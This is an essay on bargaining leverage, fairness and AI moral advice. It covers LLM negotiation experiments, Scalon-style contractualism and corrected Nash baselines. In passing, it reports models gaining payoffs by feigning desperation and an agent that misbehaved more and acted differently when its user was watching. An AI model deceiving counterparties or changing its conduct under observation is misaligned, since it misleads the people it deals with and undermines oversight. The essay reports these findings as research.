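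A language model's bias toward the stronger party could matter more than any one person's because a single model may advise millions of people. Le Pargneux and Cushman worry that human moral intuitions help inequality persist, since when Brian starts out better off, he gets the same deal as George for less effort. No experiment has measured whether AI advice adds to this effect. A developer who trains a model on moral judgments without recording whether people saw each case as a negotiation could not tell which pattern the model had learned.

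The judgments also do not show that leverage ought to count. Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that people may have acquired these intuitions because they closely track the outcomes of real negotiations. If so, using the intuitions to justify those outcomes would be circular. Many people in an unequal society could come to expect more from the weaker party because that is what usually happens. The donation setting adds another difficulty, because the same kind of participants supported opposite divisions depending on how the money arrived. A designer would need a reason other than the average judgments for treating a case as one or the other.

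People also condemn some exchanges that both sides freely consented to, even though a theory of mutual benefit predicts that they would approve. Observers may be weighing the costs and benefits themselves, or they may put a moral norm ahead of the agreement. In either case, they do not judge the exchange solely by what the parties would accept.

The ratings are still evidence about what people will find acceptable, and sometimes about which principles they hold. If nearly everyone thinks Frank should climb down for his own wedding ring, a system that insisted on a coin toss would seem strange and might be wrong. But Mullen and Bauman ask whether the existing distribution of power is just, and a survey of how people react to that distribution can't replace the argument needed to answer them.

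### Language models selling a house

Researchers have mostly tested language models as negotiators instead of moral judges. Bianchi and colleagues released an early platform for such tests, NegotiationArena, in 2024. According to *Information Bargaining* (2025), models on that platform could increase their payoffs by pretending to be desperate. In bargaining theory, a desperate party should get less, so the other models were not responding to leverage in the economist's sense.

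In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) varied leverage more directly. Four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house, with copies of the same model playing buyer and seller. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In a balanced version of the sale, pairs of human negotiators from an earlier dataset typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between the two limits.

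The researchers then changed the background story. A strong seller owned a house in high demand and was in no hurry, while a weak seller had to sell during a recession "come what may". A strong buyer was an investor with several other options. A weak buyer had young children in an apartment, a wife who wanted to move as soon as possible and no other house in view. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the models also had details about the house and the neighbourhood.

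| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

If leverage worked as expected, a strong seller would get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer would pay less than a weak one. Two of the models showed no change. With o4-mini, the seller who had to sell got $8,700 more than the seller who could wait. Only GPT-4.1-mini showed the expected effect, and only for the buyer.

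Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignored leverage. This is hard to judge because the instructions varied the story but kept the same price limits. Someone who must sell would presumably take less than $225,000 if necessary, but the weak seller had the same minimum as the strong one. If the two limits represent what each side could get without a deal, the Nash solution is $230,000 in every row. A model could then reasonably disregard the details about recessions and children, except as signs of impatience. But the models rarely settled at $230,000 either. They seem to have had trouble with something more basic than leverage, and their successors are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

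In a more recent study, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some language-model agents information about what the other side in a negotiation wanted. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often conceded what the other side valued without asking for enough in return, and the final agreement depended heavily on the opening offers. If a moral adviser simulated a negotiation like this, its answer could depend on which imagined party made the first offer, which would be no more defensible than depending on leverage, and harder to predict.

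### The skill of the model that represents you

When a model negotiates for someone, an advantage can come from the model's skill or from the person's leverage, which depends on circumstances such as Brian's other business partners. The model's skill doesn't change those circumstances. If a poor tenant has an excellent agent and a rich landlord has a bad one, the tenant still has nowhere else to live and the landlord can still wait.

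Studies do not always distinguish bargaining power from negotiating skill. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) describes models that push prices further in their own favour as having more "bargaining power", though it measures something closer to skill. It found large differences between models, and Qwen models with more parameters got better deals as both buyers and sellers. This seems to conflict with Shah and colleagues' claim that negotiating ability does not improve with better models, but they compared only four small models.

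Researchers can measure bargaining skill by giving both sides equal leverage. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer model and a seller model each submit an offer and a message in every round, and both get nothing if they never reach a deal. Because both disagreement payoffs are zero, the Nash price is halfway between the lowest price the seller would take and the highest the buyer would pay. If the item is worth 6,000 dollars to the seller and 10,000 to the buyer, for example, that price is 8,000. A deal at 9,000 would then reflect how the models negotiated, since neither side had a better fallback. The design can't show what the models would do if their fallbacks were unequal.

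*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max in simulated supply-chain deals, with each model playing both buyer and seller. All 1,440 negotiations reached agreement, but how the models split the gains depended strongly on which model bought and which sold. Even when GPT-5.2 negotiated against itself, the buyer got only 37.9 percent of the gains. Having one model play both sides therefore removes differences in skill between models, but it does not guarantee equal treatment of buyer and seller.

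Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. The company recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then AI agents did all the bargaining without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

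Among items that sold at least twice across the four markets, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Those are substantial amounts when the median price was $12. In one case, the same person sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Neither person's need for the bike or the money had changed, so the $27 difference came from how the agents negotiated. A single sale could be a fluke, but the averages also favored Opus.

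The participants did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Mullen and Bauman describe research in which people who can't tell whether an outcome is fair judge it by the fairness of the procedure. That could explain the ratings, since everyone went through the same interview and the same kind of market. Given these ratings, a designer can't rely on complaints to reveal that one party's agent is weaker.

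Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the analysis controlled for higher asking prices. The user's presence may matter more. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), an agent got a higher payout and misbehaved more often when its user, played by another model, was present during the negotiation. The effect appeared with all three models that played the user. A person with time to watch over an agent could therefore get better terms than one without, even if both have the same alternatives and use the same model.

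Better or more equal agents would remove some of this unfairness, but they would not help a worker who has no other job to go to. If both sides had perfectly skilled representatives, the result might follow the disagreement point more closely, because bad negotiating would no longer obscure its effect.

### Models as judges of unequal splits

A moral adviser needs to judge divisions as well as negotiate them. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) used a standard test from behavioural economics. One player proposes how to share $30 with another, and a language model acts as an outside judge. The model can accept the split and receive $10, or give up part of that money to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero. Several models paid to punish unequal splits, and DeepSeek-V3 did so most consistently.

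*Outraged AI* (2025) compared such punishments with those of human participants. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive. The models, which included GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models, punished far more often overall. Their punishment rose sharply when the split went from 15/15 to 16/14, then changed little as the split widened to 20/10.

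Such a test doesn't show whether these models defer to leverage, because the proposer has no better alternative that might seem to justify a larger share. A judge can condemn a 20/10 split between equals and still recommend 70/30 when one side has 40 dollars to fall back on. Human participants did much the same, favouring equality or the disadvantaged in the donation setting and the stronger party in the negotiation setting.

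Equal splits can be misleading too. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) examined agents that had to share resources for projects with different requirements. In 12.5 percent of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount, and almost half of those rounds ended with a worse result than the agents could have achieved. The paper describes equal requests as a shortcut that lets agents avoid finding out what each of them needs. A model that answers 50/50 from habit would look the same as one that deliberately sets leverage aside, at least until it was tested on a case where an equal split was clearly wrong.

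People and language models can also reach similar results through different reasoning. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had both trade under the same conditions. People made strategic concessions out of a sense of fairness, while the models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers. The paper warns that similar total gains can hide such differences. For moral advice, the useful test is to change one fact about the parties and see how the answer changes.

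### A test with 100 dollars

The divide-100 case can test this directly. Party 1 gets d₁ dollars if the talks fail, party 2 gets nothing, and a model recommends a division. The parties should otherwise be the same, including in their savings, their contribution and what they need the money for. A coin toss can decide who has the fallback, so that the fallback does not look like a reward for talent or effort. The tester then raises d₁ in steps and records party 1's share.

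Under the Nash solution, party 1's share rises by 0.5 dollars for every extra dollar of d₁. If leverage has no effect on the judgment, the share stays at 50 dollars, a slope of 0. Levine and colleagues' prompting experiment collected yes-or-no answers, so it could not have shown this difference.

The story should say that party 1 receives the money after a breakdown, not that it can collect the money by walking out. In the alternating-offers model, an option to walk out for 40 dollars has no effect, so even a perfect simulation of the bargain would have a slope of 0. The story should also keep d₁ below 50. Above that, party 1 would do better to refuse an even split, and a model might give it more just to secure a deal.

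The tester should also swap the roles, so that party 2 has the fallback in half the cases. Suppose a model follows the Nash solution but gives party 1 an extra 5 dollars because the story mentions it first. Party 1 would get 75 dollars when it has a fallback of 40, and 35 dollars when party 2 has that fallback. Half the difference is 20, which is the true effect of the fallback. The average is 55, which exceeds an even split by the 5-dollar bias. GPT-5.2's treatment of buyers and the influence of opening offers are both reasons to take this precaution. If the test uses two negotiating agents instead of one judge, the same model should represent both sides.

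It helps to ask a model both what the parties in each case would agree to and what division would be fair. A slope of 0.5 in the answers to the first question may just be a good forecast, but in the answers to the second it means that the model treats leverage as a reason for a larger share. A model that gives the same answers to both questions is not separating prediction from moral judgment.

A few extra cases would help to interpret the answers. If one party has an urgent medical bill and the model still recommends 50/50, it may be dividing equally out of habit. To find out whether a model is responding to bargaining power or only to how much each party benefits, the tester could give party 1 a fallback that neither party knows about. This can't influence their negotiation, but it still reduces what party 1 gains from a deal. People should answer the same questions. *Fair Like Us?* (2026)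 does this for resource allocation in general, giving models and humans identical problems that put them in the position of a participant.

The results from human participants show why it is useful to record the direction of the effect separately from its slope. In the stories about chores, people clearly held the weaker party to a stricter standard, but the size of the gap hardly mattered. A model that had learned this pattern might give 60 dollars to whichever party has a fallback, regardless of the fallback's size. The table shows what this and three other patterns would look like. In the last column, the 100 dollars are a donation, party 1 keeps d₁ as separate money, and the model equalises the two parties' totals.

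| d₁ | Nash solution | No account of leverage | Fixed bonus for the stronger party | Donation, equal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 45 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 | 60 | 35 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 30 |

Between 10 and 40 dollars, the fixed bonus has a slope of 0, the same as a judgment that ignores leverage. A straight line through all five points would have a slope of only 0.2, which could be mistaken for a weak version of the Nash solution. Swapping the roles reveals the bonus, because the stronger party gets 60 dollars whichever side it is on.

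The sign also matters because opposite slopes can cancel out. In the donation column, party 1's share falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar it has. If the tester averaged results from equal numbers of donations and negotiations, a model that fully deferred to leverage in every negotiation could get a slope of 0.

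## Does Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection avoid the problem?

A designer who doesn't want party 1's fallback to raise its share needs a way to judge divisions that doesn't start from what happens if talks fail. Scanlon proposed such a test in *Contractualism and utilitarianism* (1982) and developed it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

Scanlon counts an act as wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject as the basis of an informed, unforced agreement. "Informed" excludes agreements that rest on false beliefs about the consequences. "Unforced" excludes both coercion and the pressure on people in a weak bargaining position, who may have to accept bad terms "because others are able to hold out longer". The professor can hold out longer than the student, so Scanlon's definition excludes this pressure on the student. Whether his method also excludes it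 in practice depends on the method's steps.

### How the test works

A bargain lets Rawls's jazz drummer, who doesn't mind noise, play every evening. To apply Scanlon's test, one starts with a principle that would permit this, such as letting neighbours play whenever they like. One then works out what life under that principle would be like for a person in each position. The violinist next door could never play, and the drummer would bear no burden. Next, one considers alternatives, such as taking turns, which would cause each neighbour to lose half his evenings. Finally, one compares the burdens person by person. The violinist can reasonably reject the first principle because he would lose every evening under it, while nobody would lose more than half by taking turns.

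Scanlon holds that it would be unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. The strength of a complaint therefore depends on how it compares with other people's complaints. What the drummer would have without an agreement is not part of that comparison.

The people in this imagined agreement have their own interests, but unlike Nash's bargainers, they also all want to find principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Scanlon contrasts his view with the idea that morality is a device for mutual protection. If protection were all that people wanted, they would have a reason to instil moral concern in everyone else, perhaps by mass hypnosis. Someone who already wants to justify their actions has a less instrumental interest in morality.

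### Why walking away gives nobody a stronger complaint

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, contrasts his test with Gerald Gaus's theory. Gaus thought that every citizen must have sufficient reason to prefer a moral principle to having no principle on the subject. The absence of a principle then works like a disagreement point. Suppose one citizen thinks that poor people don't deserve help and is content with no principle about aid. On Gaus's view, a duty to help the poor then fails, however much they need it. Scanlon thinks Gauthier's theory shares this feature. In Scanlon's test, the citizen has to weigh his objection to helping against the poor person's objection to going without, and he cannot block the duty just by being satisfied with the alternative.

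A party's fallback can still matter, because the party gives it up by cooperating. If party 1 could earn 60 dollars alone and a principle required it to work with party 2 for 50, it would lose 10 dollars and could reasonably complain. This might justify a 60/40 split, but the Nash solution would give 80 dollars to party 1. In Scanlon's terms, party 1 has lost nothing once it has its 60 dollars, and being able to leave is no reason for it to get more. If its fallback were 40 dollars, an even split would already cover what it gave up.

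Gauthier's supporters could argue on the merits for a principle of equal gains from cooperation. They would then have to justify it to the person who ends up with 20 dollars, and they could not do that by saying that party 1 would otherwise leave.

### The worker's wage

The worker who takes a badly paid job because she has no better option is a harder case, since she agrees to the job and benefits from it. In the earlier example, the Nash solution gave her 20 of the day's 100 dollars, because she could earn only 10 elsewhere while the employer could keep 70 by hiring someone else.

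The worker's consent does not settle the matter for Scanlon. He asks what people could reasonably reject rather than what they could reasonably accept. His reason is that unusually self-sacrificing people might reasonably accept severe hardship for the good of others, but that does not mean anyone may impose it on them. The same wording also helps people who accept hardship because they are desperate.

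Suppose a principle lets employers pay as little as a worker will take. A worker living on 20 dollars a day knows that an illness or a debt could lower her wage further by making her less able to refuse. Scanlon counts this insecurity as a burden in its own right, because people have strong reasons to want assurance about how others will treat them. An alternative principle that gives workers at least half of what their work brings in would raise her pay by 30 dollars and cost the employer 30. She can reasonably reject the first principle if the money would pay her rent and the employer would hardly miss it, but perhaps not if the employer is a shopkeeper as poor as she is.

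The Nash formula rules out this even split, since the employer would rather hire the other person and keep 70 dollars. But if the other person's work is also worth 100 dollars, the employer can keep 70 only by paying that person 30, which the second principle forbids. A general principle changes the employer's alternatives as well as the deal, so the employer loses some leverage.

The employer can still hire fewer people. Suppose the higher wage leads it to cut one job in ten, and the person who loses the job falls from 20 dollars to 10. The low wage causes the larger individual loss, since it costs each of the other nine 30 dollars, but the high wage leaves one person worse off than anyone would be under the low wage. Scanlon considers both the size of the loss and how badly off people end up, and he denies that the test always favours the principle under which the worst-off person does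 best. A third principle might avoid the difficulty by having the nine workers each pay 4 dollars into a fund for the tenth, which would leave all ten with 46 dollars.

The employer's reasons for cutting the job matter too. If the job would lose money at the higher wage, the employer can cite a burden of its own. If the job would still make money and the employer cuts it to frighten the others into accepting lower pay, the tenth worker could object to any principle that permitted this.

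Scanlon expects many different sets of principles to pass his test, and where people need a shared rule, an acceptable local convention can decide which one binds them. An AI system could therefore perhaps use the test to conclude that 20 dollars is too little, but it could not calculate the right wage to the nearest dollar, which the Nash formula would let it do.

The test does not always favour the weaker party either. Suppose the professor has eight students and writes one paper a year with each. If professors had to submit joint papers, she would do the job eight times a year, a total burden of 32 on the earlier scale. If students had to do it, each would bear a burden of 4. Scanlon counts the burden a principle places on a person over time, so the professor could reasonably reject the first rule. The job would then fall to the student, as it does under the Nash solution, but not because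 she needs the paper. If the professor had only one student, she would no longer have this objection, and the two might take turns.

### A version for a computer

A programmer could reduce the test to a single instruction: choose the principle whose largest complaint is smallest. Write uᵢ(P) for how well person i does under principle P, on a scale that applies to everyone. A person's complaint is the gap between this and what they would have under the alternative that suits them best:

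complaintᵢ(P) = (the highest uᵢ(Q) among all the alternatives Q) − uᵢ(P).

In the divide-100 case, suppose the alternatives are all the possible divisions and both parties value money linearly. If party 1 gets x dollars, its complaint is the 100 − x dollars it doesn't get, and party 2's complaint is x. A 50/50 split minimizes the larger complaint, whether party 1 has no fallback, a fallback of 40 dollars, or any other fallback up to 50 dollars. Above that, party 1 would lose money by taking part, and the programmer would have to add that loss to the calculation.

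Being poor reduces a party's share in a Nash bargain but increases it under the smallest-complaint rule. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 dollars, and each person's welfare is the square root of their total wealth. Party 1 has 10,000 dollars in savings and party 2 has nothing. The Nash solution gives party 2 about 33 dollars. The smallest-complaint rule gives party 2 about 91, because the money makes much more difference to a poor person.

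However, this result about the fallback depends on which alternatives are listed. A programmer might remove every division that one party would refuse, since such proposals look unrealistic. With a fallback of 40 dollars, party 1 would refuse anything less, so party 2 can now hope for at most 60. Party 2's complaint becomes 60 − (100 − x), or x − 40, while party 1's is still 100 − x. These are equal at x = 70, so removing those divisions restores the 70/30 split and the slope of 0.5.

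Whoever writes the list of options has the same power on a smaller scale. If an employer asks a system to choose between wages of 15 and 20 dollars, the system can pick 20 and report that nobody has a serious complaint. To protect the worker, it would have to add an option the employer left out, such as 50 dollars.

The rule also requires comparing burdens between people, which the Nash solution avoids. Scanlon accepts this and makes comparability a condition for the kind of justification he has in mind. In 2025 he added that his theory doesn't need the full numerical scale that utilitarians use. It only needs to determine whether one person's reason is sufficient to reject a principle, given certain opposing reasons. This is often easy to judge, as when one person would go hungry and another would lose a small part of a large profit.

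A Nash bargain gives the poor a reason to hide their need, while the smallest-complaint rule gives the rich a reason to hide their wealth. If party 1 concealed its savings and the system believed that both parties had nothing, the split would go from 9/91 to 50/50. Scanlon's test has a partial safeguard. People have to recognise only one another's legitimate interests, so a party could not get more just by wanting the money intensely. But the system would still have to check claims about savings, debts and illness.

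### What the simple rule leaves out

A person can object to how a principle treats them as well as to the burdens it places on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes burdens by race with one that distributes the same burdens at random. The people who lose out may bear equal burdens, but only those under the racist principle can complain that it fails to respect them as persons. The worker might have a similar objection to an employer who cut her pay on learning that her child was ill. Besides costing her money, the employer has treated her trouble as an opportunity, which a score based only on welfare would leave out.

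The rule also gives no weight to numbers. Suppose a rescuer can save three people on one rock or four on another. The largest complaint is the same either way, so the rule doesn't favor either choice. Scanlon used to compare complaints strictly one against one, with a special argument for breaking ties. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* he calls the one-against-one comparison a mistake because it doesn't take everyone's reasons into account. He now lets equal reasons balance one another. If the rescuer chose the three, each of the four could object, and the reasons of the other three in their group would be enough to balance those of the three who were saved. A group's complaints still don't merge into one. Some individual must have sufficient reason to reject the principle, and other people's reasons affect how much would be lost by rejecting it. A programmer who builds in the one-against-one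 comparison would be using a version of the theory that Scanlon has given up.

*If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay on charitable giving, is less strict about numbers. It compares each person's claim to aid with every other person's, but allows that a large enough group might come before a single person if each member's claim is nearly as strong as that person's.

The test is harder to apply to smaller burdens. Suppose the worker's extra 30 dollars would cost 3,000 customers one cent each. Scanlon has no general account of when many small burdens outweigh a large one, but he thinks some small burdens should not count at all. In his example, rescuers can help a technician in severe pain only by interrupting a televised match. He considers the viewers' enjoyment irrelevant to that decision, however many people are watching. The customers' one-cent losses may likewise be irrelevant to whether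 the worker's hunger should be relieved.

But Scanlon says that relevance depends on the decision and on how the people are related, and he accepts that deciding what is relevant is broadly a moral question. The same question applies to the poor party's 91 dollars. If the two people earned the money by working equally hard, party 1 could object that its savings have nothing to do with how they should share their earnings. A programmer has to decide whether savings are relevant before calculating any complaints.

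### Does "reasonable" assume the answer?

A familiar objection is that the test is circular. If the worker can reject a low wage because it is unfair, she must already know that it is unfair, and the test adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on contractualism answers that "it is unfair" and "it is wrong" cannot serve as reasons for rejection, because they are possible conclusions of the test. Her reasons must come from what happens to her under the principle, such as hunger, exhaustion or having to beg for work each morning.

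In 1982, Scanlon admitted that he had not explained what makes a rejection reasonable and had only tried to describe it clearly. In 2025 he gave a fuller reply, arguing that "reasonable" is not in itself a moral word. For example, calling someone unreasonable for refusing to believe strong evidence is not a moral criticism. What is reasonable depends on which considerations count in the context. In his theory, these are people's personal reasons for wanting or not wanting to live under a principle, and similar reasons count equally whoever has them.

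Scanlon grants that equal weight is plausibly a moral condition. He thinks this is harmless because his aim is to explain why people should care about right and wrong, not to derive morality from something wholly outside it. He answers that justifying ourselves to one another is an appealing way to live together. An argument that began with rights would leave people asking why those rights should matter to them.

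This is a good reply to the charge of strict circularity, but it leaves much to judgment. Scanlon calls claims about reasons the bedrock of his theory, "or perhaps I should say the shifting sand". In clear cases, his explanation can also be less certain than the verdict it explains. It seems obvious that a person may keep a kidney, but much less obvious how to weigh everyone's reasons for wanting secure possession of their organs.

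For an AI designer, circularity matters less than where the system's standard of reasonableness comes from. A language model trained on ordinary people's judgments could judge it reasonable for Brian to refuse to travel but unreasonable for George, who has no other business partner. It would then be applying Scanlon's test with a standard that already reflects their unequal bargaining power. Telling the model which reasons to count, and excluding the ability to hold out, would make this less likely.

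### Aid and property

The baker's penniless customer gets nothing from a bargain but has a complaint under Scanlon's test. The customer goes hungry if bakers may keep their spare bread, whereas requiring bakers to give it away costs them a dollar a loaf. Scanlon finds it extremely implausible that morality should exclude people who cannot return a benefit.

But the next hungry customer has the same complaint, and so does the one after that. Elizabeth Ashford argued that comparing complaints in this way leads to a very demanding duty to help people in need. She thought this was partly an appropriate response to the state of the world, but also that the theory would be too demanding in better conditions. An AI assistant that applied the test to every request might keep telling its users to give away their time and money.

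Derek Parfit raises a similar objection with a case about organs. If Grey gave White an organ, Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more. It seems White could reasonably reject a principle that let Grey keep the organ. Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only one transfer. Under a general rule that organs go to whoever would benefit most, White could lose the organ again as soon as someone else needed it more. Everyone could be a donor as well as a recipient, and everyone has reason to want control over their own body.

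Scanlon's opponents framed the objection to cover money and property too, where the reply is weaker. Almost anyone might need an organ or have one to give, but someone born poor is far more likely to need money than to have a fortune to protect, so the security of large fortunes is worth much less to that person. A system that gave heavy weight to secure possessions, regardless of who had them, would protect the employer's strong position and do little for the worker.

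Existing rules can protect that position as well. Under Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices, people should comply with a widely accepted practice if they need some practice of that kind and this one is neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome. People seem to need some form of property law, since they could hardly plan if others might take their things at will, but the principle applies only if the existing form is also fair. The worker's only alternative may be odd jobs because other people own all the land and workshops. A system settling her wage would probably take their ownership as given. To apply the test fully, it would have to consider other rules about ownership, taxes or public support, which is a lot to expect in a conversation about one job.

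The system can also miss someone's complaint entirely. If it hears only from the nine workers who keep their jobs, it may never consider the tenth. For beings who cannot speak for themselves, Scanlon imagines a trustee who considers what it would be reasonable to accept on their behalf. An AI system could imagine a trustee for a person who is merely absent, but the trustee would need to know enough about that person's life to recognise a serious burden.

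### Reasonable rejection in AI design

Some proposals for AI alignment already move in this direction. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that two common targets for AI systems, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects several parties and neglect the need to justify the system's behaviour to them. They would align AI with principles that come from fair processes.

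This moves the problem of leverage from the system's calculations to the process that produces its principles. If a company could threaten to withdraw a popular product unless the other participants adopted its preferred rules, the principles would again depend on who could hold out longer. A fair process would need to guard against this, for example by giving the company no more say than the product's users.

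Gabriel and Franklin, who both helped write the original AI proposal, apply the idea to resource-rational contractualism in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* (2026), a commentary on the psychology article. They examine how well the theory captures philosophical contractualism and suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. They think this version could help both to find principles for alignment and to guide efficient moral thinking by AI systems.

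Levine and colleagues write in their footnote on alternatives to mutual benefit that much of their account would still work with a different idea of what it means for things to go well. This is true of the general architecture, since a system could still follow a rule in ordinary cases and think harder about unusual ones. The rule "Take turns with tedious jobs" can equally well summarise either an earlier judgment about reasonable rejection or an earlier bargain.

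Other parts of the proposal would have to change. Levine and colleagues' definition of a contract would exclude the baker's customer, who has nothing to offer. The Nash product and its baseline would have to be dropped. For simulated bargaining, Levine and colleagues instruct the models that a decision sets no precedent, whereas Scanlon judges acts by the general principles that would permit them. They also used mutual benefit to choose the answers they counted as correct in their experiment, so those answers would need checking.

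Scanlon's test also complicates the trade-off between accuracy and effort. The system would have to subtract the cost of computing from a score for how well it avoids serious complaints. If it used a quick method to save computing time, the operator would get the savings and the worker might get the wrong wage. She could reasonably object to a principle that allowed large errors at her expense to save the operator a few cents.

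Adopting Scanlon's test might mean giving up the simulated bargain. Scanlon now somewhat regrets the name "contractualism", because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement, whereas he thinks morality rests on facts about the reasons people have. A simulated negotiation can reliably reach the same results as his test only if the simulated parties want terms they can justify to one another and gain nothing from being able to leave.

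Deliberation offers a third approach. Southwood distinguishes theories that take people's attitudes as given, as bargaining theories do, from deliberative theories, which scrutinize them critically. He prefers not to build a contract directly on actual attitudes because so many are prejudiced or irrational. In a deliberation about wages, the employer would have to explain why the worker should live on 20 dollars, and the worker's lack of alternatives would be a poor reason.

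Southwood thinks Scanlon's account of why morality matters is not fundamental enough. Scanlon answers that theories of deliberation are no more fundamental, since they also depend on claims about what people have reason to do. The practical difference is that deliberation can change what people want, while Scanlon's test needs no conversation. Conversation has its own inequalities, since the student may hesitate to contradict the professor, and a model that plays both of them may copy her hesitation.

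In *Reasonable social cognition*, a commentary on the psychology article, Eibach and Grossmann call for research on how people approximate a standard of reasonableness. They are interested in self-distancing (looking at one's own situation from the outside) and "inner dialogue". A designer could instruct a language model to do either, then use the divide-100 case to test whether party 1's share still rises with its fallback.

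## Can a corrected starting point take leverage out of the bargain?

A designer can also keep the Nash formula and correct its inputs. The system would still look for terms that suit both parties, but party 1's fallback would raise its share less or not at all.

The simplest correction is to enter equal disagreement payoffs, whatever the parties' real ones are. If the designer replaces party 1's 40 dollars with zero, the split goes from 70/30 to 50/50. But Nash's utilities can't be compared between people, so the designer has to equalise something measurable. Money is easy to equalise, but the student and the professor would lose very different things if their paper went unpublished.

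A designer who thinks party 1 deserves part of its advantage can use a hypothetical baseline, which is what each party would have had if some unfair fact had been different. Suppose party 1 could have earned 10 of its 40 dollars with an ordinary education and gets the other 30 because it went to an expensive school. Without the effect of the school, the disagreement point is (10, 0) and the split is 55/45. The designer has to decide which facts are unfair, and the system has to estimate what would have happened without them. Nobody can check that estimate, and every 10-dollar error in it moves 5 dollars from one party to the other.

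Neither baseline removes the disadvantage of being poor. When party 2's utility is the square root of its money, an equal baseline of zero still leaves it with only 33 dollars. Setting the equal baseline higher helps. If each party's baseline is 20 dollars, party 2 gets about 47 dollars, because the dollars it needs most are no longer at risk.

### A floor under each party

*The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice* (Moehler, 2010) adds a guaranteed minimum standard of living to the Nash solution. Moehler deliberately keeps leverage in the bargain and only limits how badly off it can leave someone. People would have to agree on what the minimum includes and how to measure it.

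The designer also has to decide whether the floor rules out any final split that leaves party 2 with too little, or raises the position from which party 2 starts to bargain, as Moehler's does. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens 2020) gives a formula for the version in Moehler's later book. The formula first sets aside party 2's minimum from the 100 dollars, then also counts it as party 2's fallback while the two bargain over the rest. With a floor of 20 dollars, 80 are left. Party 1 falls back on 40 and party 2 on 20, so they share the remaining 20 equally. Party 1 ends up with 50, and so does party 2, who gets 30 plus the 20 set aside at the start.

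The table compares the possibilities when d = (40, 0).

| What the floor does | Floor of 20 | Floor of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits the final split, Nash solution | 70/30 | 65/35 |
| Limits the final split, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 64/36 | 58/42 |
| Replaces party 2's fallback, Nash solution | 60/40 | 52.5/47.5 |
| Comes out first and also replaces the fallback | 50/50 | 35/65 |

Guaranteeing party 2 at least 20 dollars in the final split does not change the Nash solution, which already gives party 2 more than that. It does change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because it lowers the most party 1 could get from 100 dollars to 80.

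Messina and Wiens doubt Moehler's argument that even a selfish party should accept the floor to keep the peace. If party 2 needs only 20 dollars, the ordinary split gives it 30, so it has no reason to fight. If party 2 needs 35, the ordinary split gives it too little, but their version of the floor leaves party 1 with 35, less than the 40 it would have without a deal. They show that, in general, the stronger party does better in a conflict than under the corrected terms whenever the weaker party's ordinary share falls below the floor.

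The proof depends on counting the floor twice. If the floor only replaces party 2's fallback, party 1 gets $52.50 and might accept that to avoid a fight. Otherwise, the floor needs a moral justification and probably someone to enforce it.

Moehler also drops the floor when there is too little to bring both parties up to it, and goes back to the ordinary Nash solution. If each party needed 80 dollars to live, party 1 would get 70 and party 2 would get 30.

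A floor can protect rights as well as income. A designer could rule out any deal that allowed access to Chloe's private email without her actual consent, however much she needed her job. Her insecurity would then not reduce her privacy, but it could still weaken her position on anything the designer had not protected, such as her share of the bonus pool.

### Payoffs created by threats

A narrower remedy is to exclude only payoffs that come from coercion, as Gauthier's proviso and the ban on coercion in Levine and colleagues' definition of a contract both do. Neither rule changes a fallback of 40 dollars that doesn't come from coercion.

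The designer has to specify what counts as coercion, which is often unclear. A landlord who refuses to renew a lease may be putting pressure on the tenant, or may just want the flat for a relative. Levine and colleagues also write that an AI agent should not be able to prevent other people's agents from achieving their goals. Taken literally, that would rule out most hard bargaining.

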